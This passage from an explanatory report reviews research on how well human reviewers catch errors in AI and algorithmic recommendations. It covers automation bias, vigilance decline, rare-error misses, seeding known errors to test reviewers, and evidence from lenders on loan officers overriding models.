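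Green and Chen then ran a larger experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, with 1,156 people assessing pretrial cases and 732 assessing loans. The participants were online workers, not judges or loan officers. Each estimated the risk in 40 real cases, in steps of 10 percentage points. The loans came from the online lender Lending Club, and about a quarter of the borrowers had defaulted. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the loan model would rate the defaulter as riskier about 71% of the time.

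To measure how far the score moved people, Green and Chen compared their estimates with those of people who had not seen it:

influence = (estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (score − average estimate without it).

If people who don't see the score put a borrower's risk at 20%, that is the baseline. If the score is 40% and someone who sees it answers 30%, its influence is 0.5. An influence of 0 means the person ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it. A reviewer who could recognise bad scores would show high influence for accurate scores and low influence for inaccurate ones.

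In every condition that Green and Chen tried, participants failed to adjust their reliance to how well the score performed, and they could not judge its accuracy or their own. Yet in most conditions the score made their estimates more accurate. This can happen because most estimates improve when people move them towards a decent score, even if those people cannot tell which scores to distrust. So a bank might find that its staff decide better with AI and wrongly conclude that they are catching the AI's mistakes.

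The gains were also modest. Green and Chen marked each estimate as 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it did not. Answering 50% every time gives 0.75. In the pretrial cases, participants averaged 0.768 across all conditions, and the risk score alone averaged 0.803.

Some participants said they nearly always followed the score, some used it as a starting point, some turned to it only when unsure, and some ignored it. An average influence of 0.5 could therefore come from a team that weighs the score sensibly, or from one in which half the people copy it and half ignore it.

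It is hard to tell from a single case whether a risk score was wrong, because a borrower with a 20% risk of default will sometimes default. An AI agent's finished work can contain a definite mistake, which makes it easier to measure how often reviewers catch errors.

### Checking an agent's finished work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people who used an AI agent to write short computer programs. The participants' job was similar to that of a bank investigator who receives a file from an agent and has to decide whether it is good enough to sign.

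Each participant had six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained a defect that made the automatic tests fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the tests but contained a silent defect that broke a less obvious requirement. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run their own examples or question the agent, and they moved on when they were satisfied.

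The participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. That is closer to the 30% assumed for the fictional bank's hurried reviewers than to the 80% assumed for its careful ones, although nobody was rushing the participants. Detection ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on a billing task, where the code had to treat approved, refunded and cancelled charges differently. A bank that measured detection on only one kind of item could therefore get a very misleading figure.

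In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they caught one. Some of those who missed it had made only generic checks, and others had seen evidence of the defect and misread it.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide to whether they had caught a defect, at least when Dissanayake and colleagues compared each person with themselves. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they caught it. People also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes, against 5.8 where they missed it), though some of the extra time may have gone on the repair.

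More skilled programmers caught more of the silent defects. Beginners caught 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results fit Bainbridge's worry about operators who no longer do the job by hand. Bank investigators may therefore benefit more from practice in investigating than from training in how to use an agent.

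*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that experienced developers take similar shortcuts, assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests or that an agent will do what its plan describes. A bank's reviewers could easily trust a completed checklist or a fluent narrative in the same way, although neither shows that the agent searched the right accounts.

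### When people follow advice and when they reject it

People also reject good advice from algorithms, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Green and Chen cite studies in which people preferred their own judgement or another person's, and forgave an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a human's. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia also often overrode risk scores that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and they relied on the scores less over time.

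*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the Joint Research Centre experiment, concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. They did pass up useful advice, but the professionals without AI also chose almost at random. The applicants' characteristics, and how closely they resembled the person choosing, explained only about 3% of the variation in those choices. Professionals who paid so little attention to income or education may have paid little attention to the AI too. The experiment also had no group that received the same advice from a human, so it cannot show that people objected to advice from a machine in particular.

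Another hiring experiment found nearly the opposite. In a University of Washington study covered in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants' choices reflected the bias in the AI's recommendations. Few studies have compared the fairness of decisions made by people, by AI and by the two together (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), so it is too early to call either result typical.

People are more likely to follow advice they already agree with. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, found that police officers followed AI recommendations that matched their professional intuition and were less willing to follow others. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, people also followed the generic AI more often when they shared its preferences. This is a poor way to catch errors, because reviewers are least likely to question the mistakes they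 would have made themselves.

Reviewers are probably also less likely to disagree when disagreeing takes more effort. In the lending experiment, a banker could reject the AI's choice by clicking on the other applicant. In the coding experiment, a participant who distrusted the code had to work out what was wrong and get it fixed. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. If effort does have this effect, a loan officer who sees an applicant's details beside a score will override fairly freely, while an investigator who receives a finished case, and would have to reopen it to disagree, will mostly accept it.

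People are more careful after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. In the coding experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed. When a correct task came in between, they caught only 1 of 11, and those 11 tasks came from just six people. Stakes may also matter. Several of the Joint Research Centre's interviewees said they would rely on AI less for important decisions, but what people say about their reliance is weak evidence. In the Centre's experiment, participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it.

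A high override rate does not prove careful review, because the same team can reject good advice and accept bad advice.

### Which remedies improve detection

A remedy can change how often reviewers agree with the AI without making them any better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose reviewers accept 90% of correct recommendations and 60% of wrong ones, and a stern warning cuts both figures by 20 percentage points. They would then catch 60% of errors instead of 40%, but they would also reject 30% of correct recommendations instead of 10%. If only one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, they would reject 99 more correct recommendations for each extra error they caught.

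In one of Green and Chen's conditions, people made their own estimate before seeing the score, then estimated again. This gave the most accurate predictions in both the loan and the pretrial cases. One likely reason is anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues note that people who see an AI's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. But people in this condition still did not rely less on the score when it was less accurate, so their improved accuracy is not evidence that they caught more of its errors.

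Deciding first also takes up reviewers' time, because they have to do the whole task before seeing the AI's answer. That would be hard to fit into the 3.6-minute check at the fictional bank. Reviewers would also have to form their first opinion from the original records, since the agent's file may be incomplete.

**Explanations.** Green and Chen also showed some people which facts had pushed the score up or down. These people predicted better than those who had no score, but they were no better at recognising when the score was unreliable. Green and Chen cite earlier research in which changing the explanation did not affect accuracy. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, everyone with AI advice saw a grade for each characteristic. People with the generic AI could see on screen that it was marking women down, but they followed it as often as others followed the fair AI.

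Explanations can also mislead. The Joint Research Centre's explanation showed the effect of each characteristic separately, which encouraged some interviewees to believe that the AI could not consider how characteristics work together. In fact, the explanation was simpler than the model. None of these tests shows that explanations helped reviewers detect more wrong recommendations.

**Warnings.** The professionals who used the generic AI were warned that it could lead them to discriminate, while those who used the fair AI were assured of the opposite. The two groups followed the advice equally often and rated it equally fair. The experiment cannot rule out that the warning had some effect, because nobody used the generic AI without it, but the warning clearly did not make people more cautious with biased advice than with fair advice. The coding participants also knew that the tests were incomplete,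 but they missed 61% of silent defects.

In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious bias, according to HRD. This result is useful for fairness, but it does not show whether participants became better at recognising wrong recommendations.

**Feedback and training.** Some of Green and Chen's participants learned the outcome of each case immediately after their estimate. Theirs was the only condition with a score in which participants did not reliably do better than those without one. Single outcomes may have misled them, since one default among low-risk borrowers does not mean that the score was bad. In the coding experiment, participants saw the results of their first three programs before starting the next three, and detection of silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. A missed defect is much clearer evidence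 of a reviewer's mistake than a single default is. But every participant saw the results, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement.

In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that teaching people about automation bias reduced their errors of commission in a flight simulator but not their errors of omission. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, which is further reason to doubt that a second signature adds much.

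**Accountability.** In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to answer for their performance. Those held accountable for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. Of the remedies here, this one and the training have the best evidence of raising detection itself, although that evidence comes from students in a simulator. Banks already hold reviewers accountable in some sense, but often for how many items they close, and the experiment gives no reason to expect that to help.

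### How much this applies to bank staff

The Joint Research Centre recruited real bankers, but gave them little chance to use what they knew. They predicted behaviour in a game, without seeing any credit history, bank statements or existing debts. Their choices earned them €4.40 on average, and no customer could complain. The researchers excluded more than a third of the bankers who started the survey because they failed questions that checked whether they understood the task. The result is good evidence that a job in banking does not by itself make someone notice or resist biased advice, but much weaker evidence of how well a loan officer would do with a full file and a procedure to follow.

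Green and Chen, whose participants had no professional training, caution against treating their results as a description of how judges or lenders behave. The coding experiment is more informative about skilled review because it tested people on work they knew how to do, but it was small and its detection rate depended heavily on the task.

Bank staff have some advantages over all these participants. They can ask a colleague or look up the original records, and they may lose their job over a serious mistake. But they may also have targets to meet, and they review for months instead of an hour.

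Bank reviewers also see far fewer errors than the participants did. Four of the six coding tasks contained a defect, and two of those failed openly, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. If an agent is right 99% of the time, a reviewer may approve dozens of files in a row before seeing a wrong one.

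## Experiments on fatigue, rare errors and time pressure

A reviewer who can recognise a wrong recommendation may still miss it because their attention has faded, because errors are so rare that they no longer expect one, or because they have too little time for each item. A bank needs to know which of these is happening, because a break may help a tired reviewer but does not make errors less rare. Most of the evidence comes from radar rooms, airports and hospitals.

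### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his experiment, in which people watched a clock hand move in regular steps for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of the early research. In later experiments, at least half of the decline came in the first 15 minutes.

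*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect. The paper also describes a long dispute over whether people become worse at telling a signal from a non-signal or only less willing to report a doubtful one. A bank would treat these problems differently, since a reviewer who has stopped reporting doubtful cases may need encouragement more than rest.

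Bainbridge's half-hour figure describes the same kind of display-watching, which has little in common with reading a case file. A double jump was over in a moment, while a file stays open until the reviewer closes it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between medical images, which also stay visible until the reader closes them, and the brief signals in vigilance experiments. The reviewer also has to read, compare and decide, which is more demanding than waiting for a jump. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* also questions how far results from boring laboratory tasks apply in an office.

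Breast screening is a closer match, because specialists examine one case after another at their own pace and very few cases contain cancer. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the work of 360 specialists on mammograms from more than a million women in England. When specialists examined 200 cases in a row without a break of 20 minutes or more, the share of cancers they detected did not fall. Their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. A Norwegian study of 610,000 women found a small decline in cancers detected, about 5% over the first 100 cases, but the specialists may have put off difficult cases until later.

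These results are evidence against the tiring-reviewer model's assumption that accuracy drops after a fixed number of reviews. But the specialists chose when to stop, and 200 mammograms took most of them a little over two hours. We can therefore infer little from the study about a bank reviewer who is in the sixth hour of the day and has a quota to meet.

### When errors are rare

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People can look for as long as they like in such searches, so they did not miss the targets because they disappeared from view.

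Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect on radiologists at work. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of cases contained cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 added cases, half of which contained cancer, in one laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

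The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, because the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this difference should have made them more careful in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

People can miss even rarer targets much more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a phone game in which players search luggage X-rays for 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They seemed to adjust to how often each kind of item appeared. A bank reviewer who regularly finds wrong dates might still miss a kind of error that almost never occurs.

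People seem to miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. This is usually sensible, as most apparent sightings of something very rare are mistakes. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most of the misses in their 60-person experiment to wandering attention. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer targets, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

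### Why a better AI can be harder to check

The fictional bank's agent gets 1% of items wrong, so a reviewer who checks 30 items a day encounters an error every three or four days. If a new version got only one item in 10,000 wrong, the same reviewer would encounter an error about once every 333 working days. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors would then catch one about every 476 working days, or roughly every two years. Between errors, careful and careless reviews have the same result, and the reviewer learns to expect no errors. Patrick Hall of George Washington University, in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, predicts that in such a job "your brain will tune out".

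Customers are still better off with the more accurate agent. In 10,000 items, the old agent makes 100 errors, and reviewers who catch 80% of them let 20 through. The new agent makes one error, so only one gets through even if reviewers miss it. But the bank can no longer assume that its reviewers would stop that error, which could be very expensive.

Wrong reversals also matter more at the 1% error rate assumed for the fictional bank. Reviewers would wrongly reverse about 100 correct decisions for every error they had a chance to catch, so the review would be worthwhile only if the average error cost more than 100 times as much as a wrong reversal. That may be true of a large money-laundering case, but it is unlikely for a small disputed card payment.

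### Less time for each item

*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people in vigilance experiments detect fewer signals when items arrive faster, even if the share of items that are signals stays the same. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 analysis of 42 studies that also linked pace to the decline in attention. The tasks closest to reading a file used letters, digits or other symbols and showed people everything they needed for a judgement at once. In these tasks, the predicted decline over a session was near zero at the slowest pace and moderate at the fastest.

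People in these experiments spend seconds on each item, not minutes. Airport screeners, for example, spend about three to five seconds on an X-ray image, according to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*. A bank therefore cannot learn from these experiments what happens when it cuts a 12-minute review to 3.6 minutes.

Working faster does not always make reviews worse. The breast-screening specialists cut their time per case by a quarter without missing more cancers, but they set their own pace and could slow down for a difficult case, which a reviewer with a quota may not be able to do. Forcing people to slow down may not help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists slowing responses among several remedies that failed to improve detection of rare targets. If a bank disabled the "approve" button for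 the first two minutes, reviewers might still not read the file.

The bank could measure the effect of haste by planting 50 known errors in files that reviewers check for 12 minutes and 50 similar errors in files they check for 3.6 minutes. If the guessed catch rates of 80% and 30% were right, reviewers would catch about 40 errors in the slow checks and 15 in the fast ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

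Someone who supervises several AI agents at once also has less time for each. Older experiments on watching several displays had mixed results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes one in which people watched three displays and their performance declined from the first signal. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* links the speed and size of the decline to the demands of the task, which may explain the mixed results. But the displays in these older experiments showed simple signals. A person supervising five agents on five investigations also has to remember how far each has got and what it has ruled out, so the older results may understate the difficulty.

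### Planting errors, as airports do

Airport screeners have an extreme version of this problem, because most will never see a real bomb. Many countries therefore require threat image projection, in which software adds a stored picture of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fake. The airport records the share of these images each screener catches. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that under EU rules, a screener who falls below the minimum has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work. At the airport they studied, screeners caught 88% of the images.

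It is harder to establish whether the system makes screeners better at finding real threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports that had adopted the system detected more threats than airports that had not. However, the two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, and the authorities keep the performance data secret.

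Becker and colleagues ran four experiments in which students searched for rare letters among similar ones. Planting extra trials with a known target, usually followed by feedback, raised detection of the real targets in all four. One experiment had two possible targets, and the researchers planted one four times as often as the other. Detection of the frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. In another experiment, detection of a letter that the researchers never planted did not improve. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often, which may explain these differences.

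If bank reviewers respond in the same way, they will get better only at finding the kinds of error that the bank plants, so the planted errors need to resemble the agent's real mistakes. The bank could, for example, reuse the agent's past errors with the customer's details changed.

The frequency of planted errors also matters. In the experiment with the 70.5% and 78.9% results, one trial in four was planted. A bank team working at full capacity would have to skip a quarter of its real reviews to copy this. Better detection would make up for that only if the skipped items contained less than about a tenth of the errors. One planted error per reviewer per day would take only a thirtieth of their time, and reviewers who had been seeing one error in 10,000 items would now see about one in 30. That may or may not be enough to keep them searching. The radiologists in the hospital study still missed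 30% of cancers when inserted cases had raised the rate to about 1%, although they received feedback only on the cases they reported as abnormal.

Planted errors can also make people too suspicious. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared two ways of using the same amount of work. In one, two people searched every image. In the other, one person searched each image, and the time saved went to searching extra images with known targets. In the more realistic of their experiments, the planted targets led people to find more real targets but also to raise more false alarms, so people distinguished targets from non-targets about as well under either method. Chen and Howe had hoped to take the idea to a clinical trial but decided not to recommend one. Their experiments were small, with 14 initial searchers in each. A bank that plants errors should track how many correct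 decisions its reviewers reverse as well as how many errors they catch.

In the American Banker article, the consultant Leigh Coney makes a similar proposal for banks, which is to insert errors into AI output occasionally, record whether reviewers notice them and share the results anonymously with the team. Coney would also have reviewers state their confidence before and after each check, because high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency. This advice is not based on a trial in a bank. The experiments suggest adding immediate feedback. Becker and colleagues recommend telling people as soon as they miss a planted target, which a team average shared later cannot do.

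### What a seeded test can measure

Suppose the fictional bank plants 200 errors and its reviewers catch 150. The measured detection rate is 75%. The usual approximate 95% interval is

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of seeded errors),

which gives 75% plus or minus 6 percentage points, or about 69% to 81%. At one planted error per reviewer per day, a team of 20 would collect this evidence in ten working days. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many planted errors.

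The figure measures the team's performance and provides little evidence about individuals. Each reviewer would have seen only ten of the errors, and if one caught eight, the interval for that person's catch rate would run from about 49% to 94%. A bank that disciplined reviewers based on their individual rates would mostly be punishing them for bad luck.

The interval also accounts only for chance, not for planted errors that are unrepresentative of the agent's real ones. Suppose 100 of the planted errors were easy and reviewers caught 95 of them, while the other 100 were hard and they caught 55, so the total is still 150. If four-fifths of the agent's real errors are hard, the detection rate for real errors is 63%, well below the bottom of the interval. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of error would reveal this problem.

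Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 airport screeners rate 600 images from their own airport onto which software had projected a weapon. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for weapons projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for weapons projected onto a bag. If bank reviewers caught 150 of 200 planted errors, their detection rate would appear to be 75%. But if they had recognised 34% of the 200 as fakes and caught all 68 of those, they would have caught only 82 of the 132 they took for real, or 62%.

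Disguising a planted file takes work, because a bank reviewer could recognise one if the customer had no history before last week. Evans and colleagues gave each inserted case a fictitious name and number with a suitable history, and blocked it from producing an official result. No radiologist reported recognising one. A bank would need similar blocks to prevent a planted case from freezing a real account or leading to a real report to the authorities.

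### Breaks, rotation, limits and second reviews

Researchers have tested breaks, with mixed results. Breaks helped in Mackworth's laboratory, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of airport screeners in which one group worked for 20 minutes at a time and the other chose when to stop, up to 60 minutes. Both groups caught the same share of projected threats. In breast screening, specialists called back more healthy women just after a break. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* also found contradictory evidence on how long people can work without a break. Letting reviewers decide when to stop has better support than a fixed timetable.

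Coney advises moving AI reviews between teams and appointing a different "AI skeptic" each week to look for errors that others have missed. The article reports no test of either idea. A new reviewer may notice things that a colleague has stopped seeing, but will meet errors just as rarely and may know less about the work. Rotating people through a queue where errors are common might help more. However, Chen and Howe note that the benefit of seeing frequent targets for a short period wears off within a few dozen items, which is about a day's work in a bank.

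Reid and colleagues recommended a maximum load for each reviewer, but none of these experiments identifies a number of files beyond which accuracy falls. A bank should therefore base its daily limit on how long a proper check takes, and lower it when the files get harder.

**Second review of closed items.** Experiments on having two people search for rare targets have also had mixed results. Becker and colleagues cite one in which it reduced the extra misses and another in which it did not. In the second experiment, according to Chen and Howe, the two people tended to miss the same targets. A second reviewer of closed items also has an even duller job than the first, because fewer of the items are wrong. If the agent errs once in 10,000 items and the first reviewer catches 70% of the errors, only about one closed item in 33,000 is wrong.

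The hospital study suggests a way to make that job easier, since all six radiologists found almost half of the missed cancers when those cases appeared in a set with many other cancers. A bank could add known errors to its sample of closed items and hide the first reviewer's decisions. The known errors would give the second reviewer a reason to keep looking and let the bank measure that reviewer's detection rate.

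## Lenders' data on what human judgement adds or loses

Lenders eventually learn whether borrowers repay, so their records can help show whether people improve on a model's recommendations when real money is at stake. But the records don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid, which can make a good override look bad or hide a bad one.

### Why the records mislead

Suppose a model recommends refusing 200 applicants. Loan officers speak to them and approve 50 anyway. Ten of those 50 borrowers (20%) default, compared with 10% of the borrowers the model approved. A manager who sees these figures might tell the officers to stop overriding the model.

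However, the officers were choosing among applicants the model had rated as poor risks. If 80 of the 200 would have defaulted, a random 50 would have included about 20 defaulters, twice as many as the officers approved. If only 40 would have defaulted, a random 50 would have included about 10, so the officers did no better than chance. The bank can't tell which is true, because it never lent to the other 150.

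The bank can more easily work out whether these overrides made money. Refusing the 50 would have earned it nothing, so the gain from overriding is whatever it earned on their loans. If each repaid loan earns $1,000 and each default costs $5,000, the bank loses $10,000, even if the officers chose twice as well as chance.

The bank cannot make this calculation when an officer refuses someone the model would have approved, because there is no loan to observe. An officer could therefore turn away many good borrowers without the bank seeing the mistakes.

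Random assignment avoids the problem. A lender can let the model alone decide a random half of its applications and have officers review the model's recommendations on the other half. Because the two halves contain similar applicants, the lender can compare the total profit from each, counting every refusal as zero, without knowing whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

A lender can also compare strict and lenient officers if it assigns applications at random. Suppose that out of every 100 applicants, a strict officer approves 50, of whom 5 default, and a lenient officer approves 60, of whom 8 default. The lenient officer has 10 more borrowers and 3 more defaults, which suggests a default rate of 30% among people whom only the lenient officer would accept. This assumes that the lenient officer would also approve everyone the strict one approves. If the two officers look for different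 things, the extra defaults could come from anywhere among the lenient officer's borrowers. The lender also learns nothing from this comparison about applicants whom both would refuse.

### Giving lenders more room to depart from a model

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran a randomised experiment with 428 suppliers that sold goods to businesses on credit. All used Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time and recommends a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, about half of the suppliers, chosen at random, received a slider for raising or lowering each recommended limit, with instructions to use it to add their expertise and private information.

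Before the experiment, actual lending in both groups differed from the recommended limits by about 51% on average. The experiment therefore compared more discretion with less, not people with a machine. The slider widened the gap by 18 percentage points. Suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and fewer large increases, but did not lend more in total.

Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others. Costello and colleagues call these late payments defaults, but the term includes any payment newly overdue by up to 30 days. Fewer debts also went to collection agencies.

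The improvement came mainly from private firms with no social media accounts. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private firms with accounts, and it made payment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. Suppliers with the slider also saw a much larger rise in orders, so some may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. This is a guess, because the order data do not show which customers placed the orders.

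Costello and colleagues did not register these subgroups in advance, which increases the risk of a chance finding, although a separate machine-learning search picked out similar firms. The experiment is good evidence that discretion can help with little-known borrowers, but two months is too short to show how much it would be worth to a bank making five-year loans.

### Human underwriters against an equation

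*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studied a large US car lender that began using an automated underwriting system in 2013. The lender randomly assigned each application to the system or a human underwriter. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans, mostly to people with poor credit.

The human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% of the amount invested, and the system's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more. About 23.5% of the human underwriters' loans defaulted, compared with 21.9% of the system's. The system also charged interest rates that were 0.44 percentage points higher on average.

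The system was a regression equation, much simpler than today's AI. The human underwriters considered similar facts, such as credit score and income, but followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into a few risk tiers. On simple, low-risk loans, the two did about equally well. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the system's stayed fairly stable. These results suggest that banks, which often send their hardest cases to people, may be making a mistake if those people have no more information than the model.

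Incentives also hurt the human underwriters' results. They earned commission and had to outbid other lenders for each loan. For high-risk borrowers, the lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value, and human-approved loans clustered just below that threshold. Among loans just below it, the system's loans had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the humans' after three years, according to Jansen and colleagues. Part of the overall difference may therefore reflect how the lender paid its underwriters rather than how well they could judge borrowers.

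The lender did not record what happened to refused applicants, but both groups drew on the same pool and made similar numbers of loans, so their overall results can be compared fairly. However, the experiment compared people with a machine. The underwriters were not checking the system's recommendations, so the experiment cannot show how many of its mistakes they would have caught.

### Officers who review an AI's recommendation

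Loan review at a small-business lender in China more closely resembles human review in a bank. From 2021 to mid-2023, the lender's AI system decided every application alone. The lender then brought loan officers back, partly because a new cap on interest rates had made it harder to charge risky borrowers more. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024.

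The AI system analyses over 20,000 variables and recommends approval or refusal, along with an amount, interest rate and term. The company assigns each application at random to an officer, who usually talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and then makes the final decision. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans in the study. This is not the officers' override rate, because the study leaves out refused applications, on which the company keeps no data.

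Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers added profit worth 0.2% of the amount lent on average, but reduced profit on about 43% of the loans. The average is not very reliable, because it depends on estimates of what each loan would have earned on the AI's terms, assuming the borrower would have been equally likely to default. The officers lent more than the AI recommended, and loan size explained most of the difference in profit. Very few of this lender's borrowers fail to repay the principal, partly because its debt collectors may contact their relatives and business associates. An officer who simply lends more will therefore tend to look more profitable.

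The differences between loans are more informative. This table shows how the officers' estimated contribution varied with what they did and the conditions they worked in.

| Circumstance | Change in the officer's contribution, in percentage points of the amount lent |
|---|---|
| The officer noted that the borrower's family would support them | +0.5 |
| The officer noted an explanation for a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.4 |
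| The officer asked for information the AI had already processed | −0.5 |
| The officer and borrower came from the same home town | −1.0 |
| The officer was behind colleagues in the number of approvals | −0.7 |
| The officer decided during the busiest hours of the day | −0.2 |

These are correlations, and some have other possible explanations. An officer may ask for a document again because the case already looks doubtful. The link with repeated requests was also no longer statistically clear when Chen and colleagues considered all the factors together. The busy-hours result is consistent with people deciding worse when tired, but haste could produce the same pattern.

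In July 2024 the company began judging officers on their default rates as well as their number of approvals. Information about a borrower's family support and business prospects then added more value, and home-town ties did less harm. But officers lost more value when they asked for information the AI had already processed, and the loss during busy hours also grew. Judging officers on defaults seems to have helped them use what they learned from borrowers, but also to have encouraged them to second-guess the AI where it was stronger.

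Evidence from outside lending also suggests that bankers do not always override badly. *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me* describes a field experiment on investment advice at a large European savings bank and, contrary to a common concern, does not find that bankers' overrides were inefficient.

### New information, or the same data again

Reviewers seem most likely to improve on a model when they have information it lacks. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, extra discretion helped with firms that had little public information. The further suppliers departed from the recommended limit, the more likely they were to have recorded a comment about the customer. In one such comment, a supplier recorded a customer's promise, made in gratitude for generous terms, that "we will eventually pay you guys". A scoring model would probably not have had that information, though a supplier would still have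 to decide whether to believe the promise.

People add less when they reread the same data the model uses. Liu compared loan officers at another Chinese small-business lender with a machine-learning model. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the results, the officers used fewer of the recorded facts than the model did and gave too much weight to the most striking ones. In medicine, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that radiologists improved on average when they received contextual information but not when they received AI predictions.

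What counts as private information also changes as models improve. Costello and colleagues suggest that their model matched human judgement on private firms with social media accounts because it could already draw on less traditional sources of data. An AI agent that reads emails and notes of telephone calls could further reduce the reviewer's advantage. A bank would need to retest periodically whether its reviewers still have any information the system lacks.

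Private information can also come from someone with an interest in the decision. Car dealers sometimes gave the human underwriters extra details that helped a borrower get credit. A loan officer from a borrower's home town may know more about them but also be more lenient. A telephone call is therefore useful only if the reviewer has the skill and the incentive to question what they hear.

Reviewers can sometimes help without learning anything new about the borrower. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people evaluated loan applications with limited or rich information, and with or without the algorithm's rationale. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate and the gains came from a fairly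 small number of corrected mistakes. Too much disagreement made decisions worse.

The most useful disagreements came when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. Seeing the reasons did not make people disagree much more often, but it helped them choose better when to disagree. This is more encouraging than the laboratory experiments, in which explanations did not help people recognise unreliable scores. The results may differ because a contradiction gives a reviewer something specific to notice, while many errors, such as an overlooked account, do not.

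Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report that evaluators at a large Asian microloan company made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. This suggests that a short summary with a few reasons, though quicker to review, might not give reviewers enough information to decide well.

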